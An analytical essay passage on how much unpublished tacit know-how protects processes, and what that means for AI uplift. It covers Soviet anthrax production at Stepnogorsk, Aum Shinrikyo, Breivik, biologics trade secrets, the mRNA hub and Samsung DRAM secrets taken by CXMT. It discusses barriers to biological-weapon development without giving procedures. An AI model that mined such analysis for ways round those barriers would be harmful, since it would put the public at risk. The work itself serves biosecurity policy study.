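These programmes could generally get materials and equipment, so she concludes that they lacked the expertise to use them. The table fits that conclusion, but the outcomes could also have other causes, because governments changed their minds, economies collapsed and managers lied to their superiors. Whether a programme counts as a failure also depends on its aim. An army needs a weapon that survives storage and performs predictably, and even the American programme mostly fell short of that standard, but someone with lower standards could consider the same result a success.

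### Stepnogorsk

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's best case is an anthrax weapon that a Russian institute designed and a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, had to produce. The factory received nearly everything that could be shipped, including extensive protocols and samples. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she writes that production still took five years. The staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to Stepnogorsk's equipment, staff and local conditions then took three years of experiments and tests (apparently part of the five), and the final weapon differed from the original. She reports that a Soviet smallpox weapon also needed its designers to come in person before another facility could produce it.

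Stepnogorsk is much stronger evidence than the table because it rules out many of the usual explanations. The recipients were professionals working for the same government, they had the documents, and nobody was trying to keep the process from them. Their position was similar to that of the Mills River brewery, which had the recipe and records but still had to dump its beer.

But missing know-how does not account for all of the five years. Stepnogorsk was a new plant in the early 1980s, and any new plant has to train its staff and get its equipment working. It also aimed to mass-produce to a military standard. Documents did not let the factory reproduce an industrial process quickly, but a small group might never attempt such a process.

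Visitors fixed some of the trouble by supplying what they already knew, and an AI model that had somehow learned the same things might have supplied part of it too. But the designers did not know in advance how the process would behave in Kazakhstan. Even full access to their knowledge would not have removed the need for tests during the three years of adaptation, though better advice might have reduced the number.

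### Teams and secrecy

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley extends her point about teams' communal knowledge to whole organisations. A laboratory's habits and division of work affect whether people pass on what they have learned. She thinks long periods of working side by side matter so much because people may pass on knowledge without noticing. On this view, a government that hires one former weapons scientist gets only a fragment of the programme's knowledge.

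Secrecy makes learning harder. Moving from laboratory samples to larger quantities brings new problems with each increase, so researchers and production staff need to talk constantly, but secret programmes try to stop them talking. Soviet authorities avoided direct links between institutes so that nobody would know too much, and she blames this for many of their difficulties with scale-up. People in the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, and in Aum Shinrikyo, also faced harsh punishment for failure, so some reported fake results. Even the threat of an inspection could lead a programme to stop work, move its equipment or destroy its own documents.

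This is a persuasive account of why large secret programmes waste money, but it is less clear what it implies for a handful of people, who have no departments to keep apart and no superior to deceive. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would answer that they also lack most of the skills a weapon requires, since each stage calls for different expertise, and that recruiting others would bring back the problems of secrecy. An AI model could weaken that answer somewhat, because it can discuss several fields with someone who is afraid to consult a colleague. But it would not give its user a colleague's practical skill, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that novices could not tell when its advice was wrong.

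### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the case that both sides would most like to cite as evidence. The group had money, scientifically trained members and several years to work, but its biological weapons failed completely. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley treats it as an example of what happens when people have materials but lack the necessary expertise.

The group's failure could also have been due to bad luck and bad management. Its members didn't dare disappoint their leader, and it pursued many schemes at once. A more patient group might have done better with the same knowledge, but one failure isn't enough to tell how much better.

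Aum's chemical and biological weapons projects had the same leader and the same culture of secrecy, but only the chemical project produced a deadly weapon, a nerve agent that killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. So secrecy and bad management cannot be enough on their own to make a project fail. The comparison also suggests that success in chemistry is a poor guide to success in biology, although the two projects had different staff and resources, and this is only one group.

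### The reply from untrained people

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think the history has made people complacent. They want AI developers to stop presuming that building a weapon requires tacit knowledge, because they believe this presumption makes safety assessments understate the danger.

*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) defines tacit knowledge as know-how that people cannot easily articulate, so anything that someone manages to put into words stops being tacit. The paper then proposes breaking up the supposedly tacit part of a task into separate abilities. It argues that a person can describe each of these abilities, and that a model might therefore be able to teach them.

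Brent and McKelvey cite as evidence people who did difficult technical work without training. Their main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian extremist who built a bomb for his 2011 attacks. He had no real scientific education and learned mostly from the internet. They devote a chapter to how he took a complicated project from idea to completion. They stress that written instructions were not enough, because he also had to choose between alternatives and deal with unexpected failures, which he managed through persistence. They also judge his work to have been more complex than the laboratory biology that worries them.

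In this case, an amateur working alone coped with unexpected failures, which is at the hard end of SecureBio's spectrum. He acquired the know-how by practising. This undermines the belief that a beginner always needs a teacher to acquire practical skill, but it doesn't settle whether a beginner needs the skill.

Breivik is also a strange case to use in an argument about AI, because he had no AI model. If an amateur with a search engine could overcome the know-how barrier in 2011, the barrier was already low and a model can lower it less. Brent and McKelvey's argument requires that the problems Breivik solved through unusual persistence would stop many other people, and that a model could get those people through. That is plausible. They tested leading models from late 2024 and concluded that these could already guide a motivated user, and today's models are far more capable. But they only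 judged the models' guidance and did not test whether beginners could follow it in a laboratory.

The historical record is also a skewed sample. Breivik is famous because he succeeded. People who tried something similar and gave up mostly left no trace, so nobody knows whether one in three such attempts succeeds or one in a thousand. The argument from failed state programmes has almost the opposite weakness, because a small project that succeeded and stayed secret would be missing from the table.

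Brent and McKelvey's comparison between bomb-making and biology is the most doubtful step, because the number and difficulty of the operations are only part of what makes a job hard. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that living organisms are less predictable than other weapons materials, because they change over time and react to small differences in handling. Experience with one organism often transfers poorly to another. If she is right, a person could master a long chemical procedure and still struggle with a shorter biological one. Aum's record also suggests this. But students learn to work with living cells every year, so unpredictability does not put all such work beyond a beginner.

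### How much weight the history can bear

The interviews behind the sceptical case also have weaknesses. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley spoke to people decades after the events, and veterans may like to remember their work as difficult. But their first instinct was to say it was easy. When she asked a former Soviet scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, he said of course they could. She then asked him to go through the whole process in order. At each stage he thought of something else they would need to know, and by the end he had decided it was not so simple. Former American weapons scientists did the same.

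This could mean that experts forget how much they know until someone makes them spell it out. It could also mean that looking for obstacles makes a task seem harder than it is, as listing every step in moving house might. Either way, it is a reason to be careful with quick expert estimates in this field, including reassuring ones.

The two sides are also partly talking about different projects. Stepnogorsk is good evidence that people cannot quickly reproduce a large military process in a new place from documents, and Breivik is good evidence that an amateur can sometimes learn difficult practical work alone. These findings are compatible, but neither is much evidence about a small group that wants a biological weapon, even a crude one. MacKenzie and Spinardi left open the possibility that such a group could build a crude nuclear weapon. In biology, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks even a modest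 terrorist project would have to get through several stages that each demand different skills, while Brent and McKelvey think a determined amateur with an AI model could learn what each stage requires. The historical cases cannot settle this disagreement because Aum is the only one that involves a similar group.

The evidence from these programmes is also old. Most of them ended by the early 1990s, before laboratories had much of their present equipment and long before anyone could ask an AI model for help. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that people have wrongly predicted since the 1980s that each new technology would make biological weapons easy. That is a fair reason to distrust the next such prediction, but it doesn't show what current models can do.

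A comparison with drug companies would help explain why the Stepnogorsk factory took so long. They also move biological processes between sites, but legally, with experienced staff and without having to hide from inspectors. If they have similar trouble, the Soviet system was probably not the main reason for the delay.

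## How much do drug makers and bioproducers leave unpublished?

To get an American patent, a drug company must describe its invention in enough detail that someone skilled in the field could make and use it. In exchange, the company can stop others from copying the invention for about 20 years. Trade secret law instead protects valuable information only while the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. That protection has no fixed term, but it doesn't stop a rival from working out the secret independently or by studying the product.

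In theory, an inventor has to choose between patenting an invention and keeping it secret. The American judge Learned Hand wrote in 1946 that an inventor "must content himself with either secrecy or legal monopoly". *Trade Secrets in Biologic Medicine* (Feldman, 2022) describes how drug companies get both.

### Patents and secrets on the same drug

The simplest way for a company to keep its know-how secret is to patent the drug without disclosing the best way to make it. The law still requires inventors to disclose the best method they know, but since 2011 rivals have not been able to use its omission as grounds for overturning a patent, and patent examiners can rarely detect it. A company can also describe its process too loosely to be of much use, for instance by giving wide ranges of temperature and concentration. The patent on Enbrel, an arthritis drug, lists hundreds of techniques and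 materials for making the active protein, but only a few of them would produce something close to Enbrel. A person or AI model that has read the patent would still have to work out which ones.

Some gaps are unintentional. Companies file patents early, often years before a drug reaches the market, so a patent may leave out the process the factory ends up using because nobody had developed it yet.

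Feldman finds trade secrets at every stage of a drug's life. Companies keep secret which cells they use, how they grow them, how they purify the product, how they adapt a laboratory process for the factory, and how they test whether a batch is good. In 1999 a Delaware court found that SmithKline Beecham had misused Merck's vaccine secrets, partly because its production conditions matched Merck's and there was no innocent explanation.

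In one survey, drug manufacturers rated secrecy about twice as effective as patents at protecting their processes. The survey is good evidence of what protects sales, but a secret can protect sales without preventing others from making the drug.

### "The process is the product"

Aspirin is a small molecule. A chemist can draw its structure, make it by any route that works and check that the result is aspirin. Biologics are medicines that come from living things, and many are proteins that engineered cells produce. These proteins are much larger than aspirin, and the cells attach sugars to them in patterns that vary between cell lines and can affect how patients respond. Manufacturers often cannot describe such a product completely by measuring it. People in the industry say that "the process is the product" because they keep the product the same by keeping the process the same.

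A company that wants to sell a biosimilar, a close copy of a biologic, can buy the original and measure it. It then has to choose its own cells, find conditions in which they make nearly the same protein, purify the protein, compare it with the original and make adjustments. It also has to run clinical trials, which makers of ordinary generic drugs can skip. Feldman says the experiments alone can take up to a decade. According to The Incidental Economist's *Scientific barriers to entry of biosimilars*, a modern biologic costs about 100 times as much to reverse engineer as a small-molecule drug.

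Price and Rai (2016), in *Manufacturing Barriers to Biologics Competition and Innovation*, blame trade secrecy for many of these barriers. They also argue that manufacturing know-how is less tacit than it seems. To get a biologic approved, a company has to tell the regulator in detail how it makes the product, so its staff have already had to write down the relevant tacit knowledge. They want governments to give companies incentives to publish these files. If they are right, much of the unpublished know-how is in private records, which a company could use to train a model.

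The files are probably less complete than this suggests. Feldman says companies sometimes keep new manufacturing methods out of their applications, because unfamiliar methods can slow approval. Companies also don't know everything about their own products. The makers of Eprex, an anaemia drug, replaced one of its inactive ingredients to reduce the risk of contamination. Some patients then had a severe immune reaction that made their anaemia worse. Feldman uses this case to show how hard it is for a rival to copy a biologic without the details of the process, but the company that made the mistake had all those details. As with the impurity in Fogbank, nobody there realised that the ingredient mattered, so a rival with complete access to the company's files would not have learned of the danger.

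Weires (2019), in *Recent Advances in Biologics Manufacturing Diminish the Importance of Trade Secrets*, disagreed with Price and Rai about how long the problem will last. Newer imaging and magnetic resonance methods can show how large proteins fold and which sugars they carry. A rival that can measure the product well enough has less need to know how the original company made it. Weires also expected methods that make proteins without living cells to give more predictable results. She conceded that the best measurements might be too slow or expensive for early development, and her argument was partly a forecast. It still shows how a know-how barrier could fall without anyone revealing a secret.

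Both secrecy and patents can keep rivals out. A Petrie-Flom Center (2021) commentary describes a later article in which Price and Rai argued that invalid patents on manufacturing methods may be blocking biosimilars. A shortage of biosimilars therefore doesn't prove that nobody else knows how to make the drug.

The most extreme case is Premarin, a treatment for menopause symptoms made from hormones extracted from the urine of pregnant mares. American regulators approved it in 1942. According to Feldman, the company did not write down the details of its process until Canadian regulations required it to, which is the effect Price and Rai describe. The patents on the extraction methods expired in the 1970s. Sales reached nearly $1 billion in 2016, giving rivals a strong incentive to make an equivalent, but none had an approved one when Feldman wrote. One rival had tried with help from a former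 consultant to the manufacturer, until a court permanently stopped it in 2003.

Premarin's monopoly has since ended. The Cancer Letter's *Premarin’s 84-year hold on the market ends* (2026) reported that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved a generic version, and Chain Drug Review's *Ingenus launches first FDA-approved generic for Premarin tablets* reports that it is now on sale across the country. The secret outlasted the patents by about half a century, but part of the delay in getting a generic approved came from the standard a copy had to meet. The FDA had decided that scientists could not say for certain what Premarin's active ingredients were until they had characterised the drug better, which made it hard to prove that a copy contained the same ones.

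### What research papers leave out

Research papers ought to be a better source than patents, since scientists write them partly so that others can check the work. Two drug companies have reported how often they could reproduce published results.

In 2011 scientists at the German company Bayer described 67 projects in which the company had tried to build on published findings, mostly about possible targets for cancer drugs. Bayer's own results fully agreed with the published ones in about 20 to 25% of the projects. In 2012 Glenn Begley, a former head of cancer research at the American company Amgen, and the cancer researcher Lee Ellis reported that Amgen had tried to confirm the findings of 53 landmark papers and had succeeded with 6.

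Missing know-how could explain some of these failures. A paper might leave out a detail as simple as the length of the wire in the TEA laser. But a finding can also fail because it was never true. Suppose, as an invented example, that scientists test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true. If their experiments detect half of the true ones and wrongly confirm 5% of the false ones, they will have 50 true findings and 45 false ones to publish. Nearly half of the published findings would then be wrong, even if every paper described its methods perfectly. Small samples, weak controls and the habit of publishing only the best-looking results would all raise that share.

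When Amgen's scientists could not confirm a finding, they tried to contact the original authors. In some cases they exchanged materials with them or repeated the experiment under their direction. Similar help had allowed the laser builders and, eventually, the physicists in Glasgow to succeed. Amgen still could not confirm 47 findings, which suggests that many of them were weaker than the papers made them look, although it did not say how many of those attempts involved such help. Neither company listed the studies it had tried to repeat, so outsiders can't check whether its own scientists made mistakes.

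The two reports are therefore a poor measure of how much know-how is missing from papers. They also concern scientific claims rather than production processes, and a process that has supplied a medicine for years works. False findings could be as much of a problem as missing details for someone relying on a model trained on the literature.

### Moving a process on purpose

When the owner of a process wants another factory to use it, the two sites carry out a technology transfer, so the receiving site doesn't have to reverse engineer anything. The sending site usually starts by handing over documents: a description of the process, its operating procedures, the tests it uses and the specifications for equipment and materials. The receiving site checks these against what it has.

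Staff then travel between the sites so the newcomers can watch the process and try it under the supervision of experienced people. The new site makes trial batches, and the two sites check whether the results match those of the original process within limits they agreed in advance. If a batch falls outside the limits, they look for the cause and try again.

*‘Our project, your problem?’* (Herder and Benavides, 2024) describes the usual method of transfer as a mix of hands-on sharing and detailed written procedures. It adds that mistakes still happen, for example because a protocol is not specific enough. The sender in a lawful transfer has every reason to explain the process fully, so these mistakes are better evidence of the limits of documents than gaps in a patent are.

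### The mRNA hub

In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) began a project that came close to testing what happens when the owners of a process refuse to help. It wanted poorer countries to be able to make mRNA vaccines, which give the body's cells genetic instructions for making a harmless piece of a germ. In June it chose Afrigen, a small company in Cape Town, as a hub to develop a COVID-19 vaccine and pass the method on to manufacturers elsewhere. The WHO ran the programme with the Medicines Patent Pool, which negotiates licences for medicines.

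Herder and Benavides interviewed 35 people connected to the programme. The hub's first budget assumed that an established mRNA company would share its technology, but none would. "They didn't even want to talk," Afrigen's chief executive, Petro Terblanche, told the researchers.

Afrigen had its own candidate vaccine within six months, though The Express Tribune's *In world first, South Africa's Afrigen makes mRNA Covid vaccine* describes the first batches as laboratory-scale amounts, measured in microlitres (millionths of a litre). People had warned Afrigen that enclosing the mRNA in tiny particles of fat would be difficult. The company bought a machine for the job, and its manufacturer also sold a ready-made mixture of the fats. Afrigen's scientific director, Caryn Fenner, wondered afterwards "what was all the hype about really?" The manufacturer had built much of the know-how into its product,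 as the designers of the bread machine did with kneading.

Afrigen also had excellent advisers. A laboratory at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg designed the DNA template for the vaccine from public information. Its scientists already had experience with mRNA treatments and, according to the university's *mRNA vaccine technology is key to Africa’s public health independence* (2026), passed on what they knew. In March 2022 Afrigen signed an agreement with the US National Institutes of Health, which had helped Moderna develop its COVID-19 vaccine. The American scientists shared their knowledge and hosted Afrigen's staff for training. The University of Pennsylvania, whose researchers had done some of the basic work behind mRNA vaccines, contributed too. A laboratory in Marseille tested the vaccine in hamsters, and Afrigen paid a company in India to run safety studies.

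Afrigen lacked the originators' private records, but it could talk to some of the people who had helped invent the technology. Its six months of work show that a well-connected professional team can manage without a company's files, but they are much weaker evidence about what someone without such contacts could do.

Production for human trials took far longer. In 2022 Terblanche aimed to make a batch fit for people by that November. Cullinan (2026) reported in *‘Failure was Never an Option’* that the South African regulator certified Afrigen in May 2026 to make material for early human trials. That was nearly five years after the WHO chose the company and three and a half years after Terblanche's target.

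It's hard to say how much of the delay was due to missing know-how. Demand for COVID-19 vaccines fell, which gave Afrigen less reason to hurry with its own. Donors had promised the programme $117 million but had paid only $89 million when Herder and Benavides wrote, and Terblanche told them that Afrigen was financially vulnerable. Certification also takes a great deal of work unrelated to rediscovering a rival's process. No similar hub got help from Moderna or Pfizer, so there is no assisted hub to compare Afrigen with.

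Afrigen's transfers to other manufacturers show how long it takes to share a process when its owner wants to help. In Health Policy Watch's *Update on the mRNA Technology Transfer Programme* (2024), the WHO and the Medicines Patent Pool said they had sent partners information as it became available, and that Afrigen would then demonstrate the process to each partner in Cape Town. The first demonstration, for the vaccine company Biovac, was in 2024. WHO's *The mRNA vaccine technology transfer programme* says that transfer was completed in September, so this stage took nine months at most. Biovac was an easy case because it was in the same city and had been part of the project from the start. The process it received was also small-scale, and the Medicines Patent Pool (2025) plans to help manufacturers reach commercial production in a second phase, from 2026 to 2030.

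People in the programme disagreed about who should do the teaching. The Medicines Patent Pool set up its own transfer team, which answered partners' questions about buildings, equipment, the process and troubleshooting but did no laboratory work. Amin Khan of Afrigen, who had more than 30 years in the industry, told Herder and Benavides that a remote group could not do the job and that the teachers should be experts from the site sending the technology. The WHO and the Medicines Patent Pool replied that their approach left Afrigen free to develop the process and had worked so far.

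Much like that team, an AI model advising a factory would have documents and general expertise but no experience of running the process. If Khan is right, a model would also be a poor substitute for visits. The programme did not compare the two ways of teaching, so its results can't settle the argument.

Technology transfer can be slow even when the owner is willing. Biovac acquired the basic technology for a cholera vaccine from the International Vaccine Institute in South Korea. *South Africa's Biovac aims to dramatically increase vaccine production* (Imray, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the vaccine was in clinical trials and that Biovac hoped to be making it from start to finish by late 2028. Trials and approval will take up much of the remaining time. Still, lawful projects with international support have also needed years to set up production, so Soviet secrecy and mismanagement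 were probably not the only reasons Stepnogorsk took five years.

### Would a rougher version do?

Much of what drug companies keep secret helps them make more of a drug, more cheaply, with the same result every time and in a form regulators will accept. Someone who only wanted a working medicine might be able to ignore most of it. If so, the barrier would be much lower than the decade a rival spends on a biosimilar suggests.

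Premarin gives this objection some support. Long before any generic was approved, the FDA approved a synthetic alternative called Cenestin. Relias Media's *Synthetic Conjugated Estrogens, A Tablets (Cenestin — Duramed)* reports that it contained nine of the ten known oestrogens in Premarin, and that nobody was certain the two drugs had identical effects. The FDA still approved it for short-term treatment of symptoms such as hot flushes, because it had worked in a randomised trial. Rivals could therefore treat hot flushes without knowing the secret that stopped them from making Premarin. Cenestin was not a complete replacement, though, because it wasn't approved for osteoporosis, which Premarin was also used to treat.

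The mRNA hub supports the same conclusion, since Afrigen took six months to make a laboratory sample and nearly five years to get its certificate. Medicines Patent Pool's *Promising Toxicology Study Results Advance the mRNA Technology Platform* (2025) reported that the vaccine raised no safety concerns and produced a strong immune response in a study done before any human trial. But when the certificate arrived in 2026, it was still unknown whether the vaccine protected people, because Afrigen had only just gained permission to make doses for human trials.

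The objection also overlooks that the same know-how can make a drug both effective and profitable. Keeping a product the same from batch to batch satisfies regulators and saves money, but it also protects patients. An apparently harmless change to Eprex made some patients worse. Yield matters commercially, but a process that produces too little can't supply a usable dose. Companies use secret tests on each batch both to win approval and to check whether the batch is any good. Without those tests, a maker might not be able to tell whether its medicine worked.

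## How long does unpublished know-how protect chip makers?

Chip making is one of the best-documented tests of how long unpublished know-how can delay a rich and determined rival. Chinese companies have had years of state support, have hired experienced engineers from competitors and, according to South Korean prosecutors, have worked from stolen documents. Court cases against several of those engineers provide unusually good evidence of what they took.

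Government policy also depends on how long this know-how protects chip makers. Since 2022 the United States has restricted both sales of advanced chip-making equipment to China and the help Americans can give certain Chinese factories. Those rules only work if Chinese companies can't quickly learn to make what they can no longer buy, or to do without it.

### Why the same machines can make worse chips

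A factory makes hundreds of chips at once on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. It adds a layer of material, prints a pattern on it with light, etches parts of the layer away and repeats the process. One generation of Samsung's DRAM, the main memory in computers, takes about 600 steps, each with its own settings. The yield is the share of finished chips that work.

With so many steps, tiny differences in error rates add up. In a hypothetical process with 600 steps, if each step ruins one chip in 1,000, about 55% of the chips will survive. If each step ruins two in 1,000, only about 30% will. In real production, a slightly wrong layer may cause no trouble until many steps later, which makes the cause hard to find.

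A new factory usually starts with poor yields. Engineers improve them by measuring the bad wafers, working out which step probably caused the fault, changing something and trying again. A wafer can take two or three months to process, so even a rich company that runs many wafers in parallel gets only a few complete rounds of this a year. The right settings also vary between individual machines, so two factories with the same models could still need different settings.

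### Copy Exactly

Intel used to let each new factory adapt a process to its own equipment, and its engineers liked to make improvements. For one generation of chips, a fault held up a new factory for three months, and its yields took about a year to match the original factory's.

In the 1990s Intel introduced a policy called "Copy Exactly", which required a new factory to copy everything that might affect the process, down to the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them. Engineers could not use a different pump even if it gave the same pressure. The length of a cooling hose had once had a disastrous effect on the process, and even air pressure and the temperature of the rinsing water could matter. Intel copied everything because nobody could list all such details in advance.

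If the new factory's results still differed, engineers had to find the cause rather than adjust another setting to compensate. In one case, they took only a week to find that someone had made a typing mistake while entering a recipe, because there were so few differences to check.

Intel reported that its next factories matched the original yields from the first wafers. This before-and-after comparison comes from the company that invented the policy, and Intel was changing much else about its production at the time. But Intel says it transfers new processes "identically" from a development factory to the others, so it evidently still thinks the policy is worth the trouble.

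Copy Exactly lets Intel reproduce a process without first working out which unrecorded details matter. An exact copy of the old plant might have done the same for Fogbank. But the method requires access to the original factory and the freedom to buy the same machines, and a rival with a stolen recipe may have neither. An AI model trained on every Intel recipe would have no information about the hose unless someone had recorded its length.

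In the 1980s, Japanese firms were better than Intel at making chips. The historian Christophe Lécuyer writes that by 1985 Intel's weakness in production clearly threatened its survival. Intel adopted Japanese manufacturing technology and procedures, and caught up by the early 1990s. So a leading chip company, with no export controls in its way, needed at least five years to close the gap.

### Hiring, suppliers and theft

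Equipment makers sell to competing chip companies, and they need to know how their machines perform in real factories. In Taiwan, this led to a prison sentence for Chen Li-ming, who had worked on yields at TSMC before joining the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, one of TSMC's equipment suppliers. TSMC makes the most advanced chips for firms such as Apple and Nvidia. According to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026), Chen repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential information so that his new employer could win more orders. Domino Theory, drawing on the court's summary, reports that one of them opened a file of trade secrets on his work laptop during an August 2023 meeting at TSMC's headquarters.

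Prosecutors said photographs of the documents let Tokyo Electron evaluate and improve its etching machines for TSMC's newest process. In April 2026, the court sentenced Chen to 10 years in prison and fined the subsidiary NT$150 million (nearly $5 million). Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026) reported that the Supreme Court rejected two of the defendants' appeals in July. Tokyo Electron said it had found no evidence that the secrets reached anyone else.

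TSMC has not dropped the supplier. DIGITIMES's *日本熊本二廠2028年投產目標不變 魏哲家強調TEL仍是台積電優秀供應商* (2026) reported that TSMC's chairman told shareholders in June 2026 that the two companies still had a good working relationship. A chip maker can hardly do without its suppliers, even though they are the firms best placed to learn its secrets.

Know-how can also leak when employees change jobs. In August 2026 the Seoul High Court upheld an 18-month sentence for a former employee of SK Hynix, Samsung's main Korean rival. *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets* (Wang, 2026) reports that he leaked secrets about image sensors to Chinese companies while looking for a new job, including at Huawei's chip unit. A month earlier, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted a former TSMC deputy manager for allegedly copying 21 confidential documents for use in China (James, 2026, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC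 manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*).

These cases involve only people who got caught. They also leave out the experience that engineers can lawfully take to a new employer, which may well be worth more than the documents.

### Samsung's recipe in China

The case of CXMT, a Chinese memory maker founded in 2016, is the most useful for judging how much a recipe is worth. Samsung had spent five years and about 1.6 trillion won (more than $1 billion) developing an 18-nanometre DRAM process, according to *HBM 잘나가자 삼성·SK하이닉스에 특허공세…美 소송부터 中 기술유출까지* (권, 2026). South Korean prosecutors say a Samsung researcher leaving for CXMT copied hundreds of the process's steps by hand. *S. Korea Charges 10 with Leaking DRAM Technology to China's CXMT* reports that the notes covered equipment, the order of the steps and ways to improve yields, and that CXMT used them to reconstruct the process.

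Prosecutors also describe a written plan called Project Hefei. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM*, CXMT planned to get the recipe by September 2016, hire key Samsung engineers by October, finish development in July 2017 and be making 10,000 wafers a month by August 2018. It had first tried to work from the combined memories of the engineers it already had. The plan to get the recipe suggests that their memories were not enough, though a company in a hurry would probably have wanted both.

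The courts have accepted much of this. One court sentenced a former Samsung engineer to seven years and thought the leak had given CXMT a head start, Tom's Hardware reports. In September 2026 another defendant, a former Samsung manager, admitted for the first time, on appeal, that the process CXMT used was Samsung's, according to *"100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (채, 2026). People appealing against long sentences have a reason to show remorse, but *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China* (Diep Anh, 2025) reports that prosecutors had also found a 98.2% match between CXMT's materials and Samsung's.

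CXMT apparently had a nearly complete recipe and people who had used it, but it still announced its first DRAM chips a year late, in 2019. Prosecutors date volume production with the stolen technology to 2023, after CXMT had adjusted and tested the data, according to IBTimes UK's *Samsung Execs Charged in Massive 10nm DRAM Trillion-Won Leak to China*. Turning the recipe into a product took between three and seven years, depending on which date is the fairer measure.

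The five years Samsung took to develop the process are a poor guide to how long CXMT would have needed without the stolen recipe, because Samsung already had factories, staff and decades of earlier DRAM to build on. TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* (2026) reports testimony that CXMT began without even basic laboratories. The theft surely saved CXMT time, but nobody can say how much.

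CXMT also had other sources of know-how. SemiAnalysis traces its core technology to Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009 and left behind patents and a memory cell design. This makes it harder to tell how much the stolen recipe helped. It also shows that a company's know-how can outlive the company and pass to a firm that never competed with it.

### How far China has caught up

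CXMT is now the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker. *中 CXMT, 4F² 시제품 검증…'세계 최초 양산'은 미지수* (권, 2026) reported in November 2026 that CXMT's quarterly revenue was up 613% on a year earlier, although a worldwide memory shortage has presumably helped. The company says it has tested a prototype of a new kind of DRAM whose memory cells take up about a third less space. Samsung, SK Hynix and the American company Micron have been researching the same idea, but none of them sells it yet. CXMT has not given a yield or a date for mass production.

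CXMT is further behind in high-bandwidth memory, which stacks layers of DRAM to feed data to AI chips. It is working on HBM3E, a generation older than what the Korean companies now supply. Its yield is 20–30%, against roughly 70% at SK Hynix. In the 600-step example, those yields would mean that CXMT loses about 2.3 chips in 1,000 at each step and SK Hynix loses 0.6. This is only a rough guide, because the real process also involves stacking the chips, but it shows how a large gap in yield can come from faults that are hard to notice at any one step.

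Export controls and missing know-how both contribute to the gap. Controls can't have been the main cause of CXMT's trouble before 2022, because it could still buy most of the equipment it wanted. Since then, a Chinese factory may have had to use a substitute for the machine named in a recipe. Its engineers then have to find new settings, so the controls can make the company's existing know-how less useful.

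The controls also encourage Chinese companies to learn. According to 권's report, people in the industry think CXMT is making high-bandwidth memory despite the low yield because Chinese firms struggle to buy it abroad. Customers with no alternative will pay for a process that wastes most of its chips, and CXMT's engineers can learn from every bad wafer.

Equipment matters most in lithography, the printing of patterns with light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which can print the finest patterns, and it has never been allowed to ship one to China. SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker, has made fairly advanced chips with older machines by printing some layers in several passes. Each extra pass adds steps that can fail, so SMIC could get lower yields than TSMC even if it had all of TSMC's know-how.

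China is trying to build its own machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had a prototype that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. This control also depends on unpublished know-how, held by ASML and its suppliers, because blocking the sale of a machine would achieve little if anyone could build one from its patents. As with DRAM, China has tried to get this know-how by hiring people who have it.

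### Can a language model plan the process?

Language models can draft a sequence of factory steps and explain it fluently, but Banad and Sharif (2026) argue in *Physics-informed generative AI for semiconductor manufacturing* that these plans often can't work in a real factory. Models propose steps that the available tools can't carry out, sequences that would overheat or contaminate the wafer, and settings outside the factory's approved range, so even a plan that is 95% right may produce only scrap.

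That is an informed opinion rather than a measurement. The paper gives no failure rate, and it supports this point with a 2023 study of design and manufacturing in general. Models have improved a lot since then. Some of the mistakes also look easy to prevent, since a factory could give the model a list of its tools. Banad and Sharif also want to connect the model to software that checks every plan against the factory's rules and limits. Both fixes need private records, so they would help a factory's own engineers much more than an outsider trying to copy them.

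Their point about data is likely to hold for longer. Factory data is scarce, companies rarely share it, and it changes whenever someone replaces a part, a material or a tool. A model trained on last year's logs may therefore recommend outdated settings. Unlike a brewery's recipe, which mostly stays current, chip know-how goes out of date, so someone who steals the records once will fall behind again unless they also learn how to update them.

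A model may be more useful for finding faults. Like an experienced engineer, it could suggest why a layer is peeling or which measurement to take next, and CXMT must have faced many such questions during its years of adjustment. But somebody still has to run the wafers, whether a model or an engineer chooses the next test (the equipment maker Lam Research has compared the two). Better advice would reduce the number of attempts, but each full attempt would still take months.

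### Why factories don't share their data

A software company that wants to build a better model for chip makers must first persuade them to share their data. Many refuse because the company also works for their competitors. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Using AI To Glue Disparate IC Ecosystem Data*, published about two years after ChatGPT was released, Kunle Olukotun of the AI company SambaNova asked whether a firm would want its design knowledge to reach a rival through its software vendor. A case involving a Tokyo Electron subsidiary makes this fear look reasonable. Investigators found that the subsidiary's cloud storage still held TSMC's trade secrets, including technology for making chips below 14 nanometres and details of the related equipment and chemical processes.

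Chip makers' private records can be disorganised as well as secret. Much of the data sits inside individual machines in incompatible formats, and some of it is on paper. Two identical columns of numbers might be duplicates, or readings from two sensors that happened to agree that day, and only someone who knows the machine can tell. Jon Herlocker, who ran a company that sells AI to chip factories, told Semiconductor Engineering that these organisational problems were a bigger obstacle than the technology.

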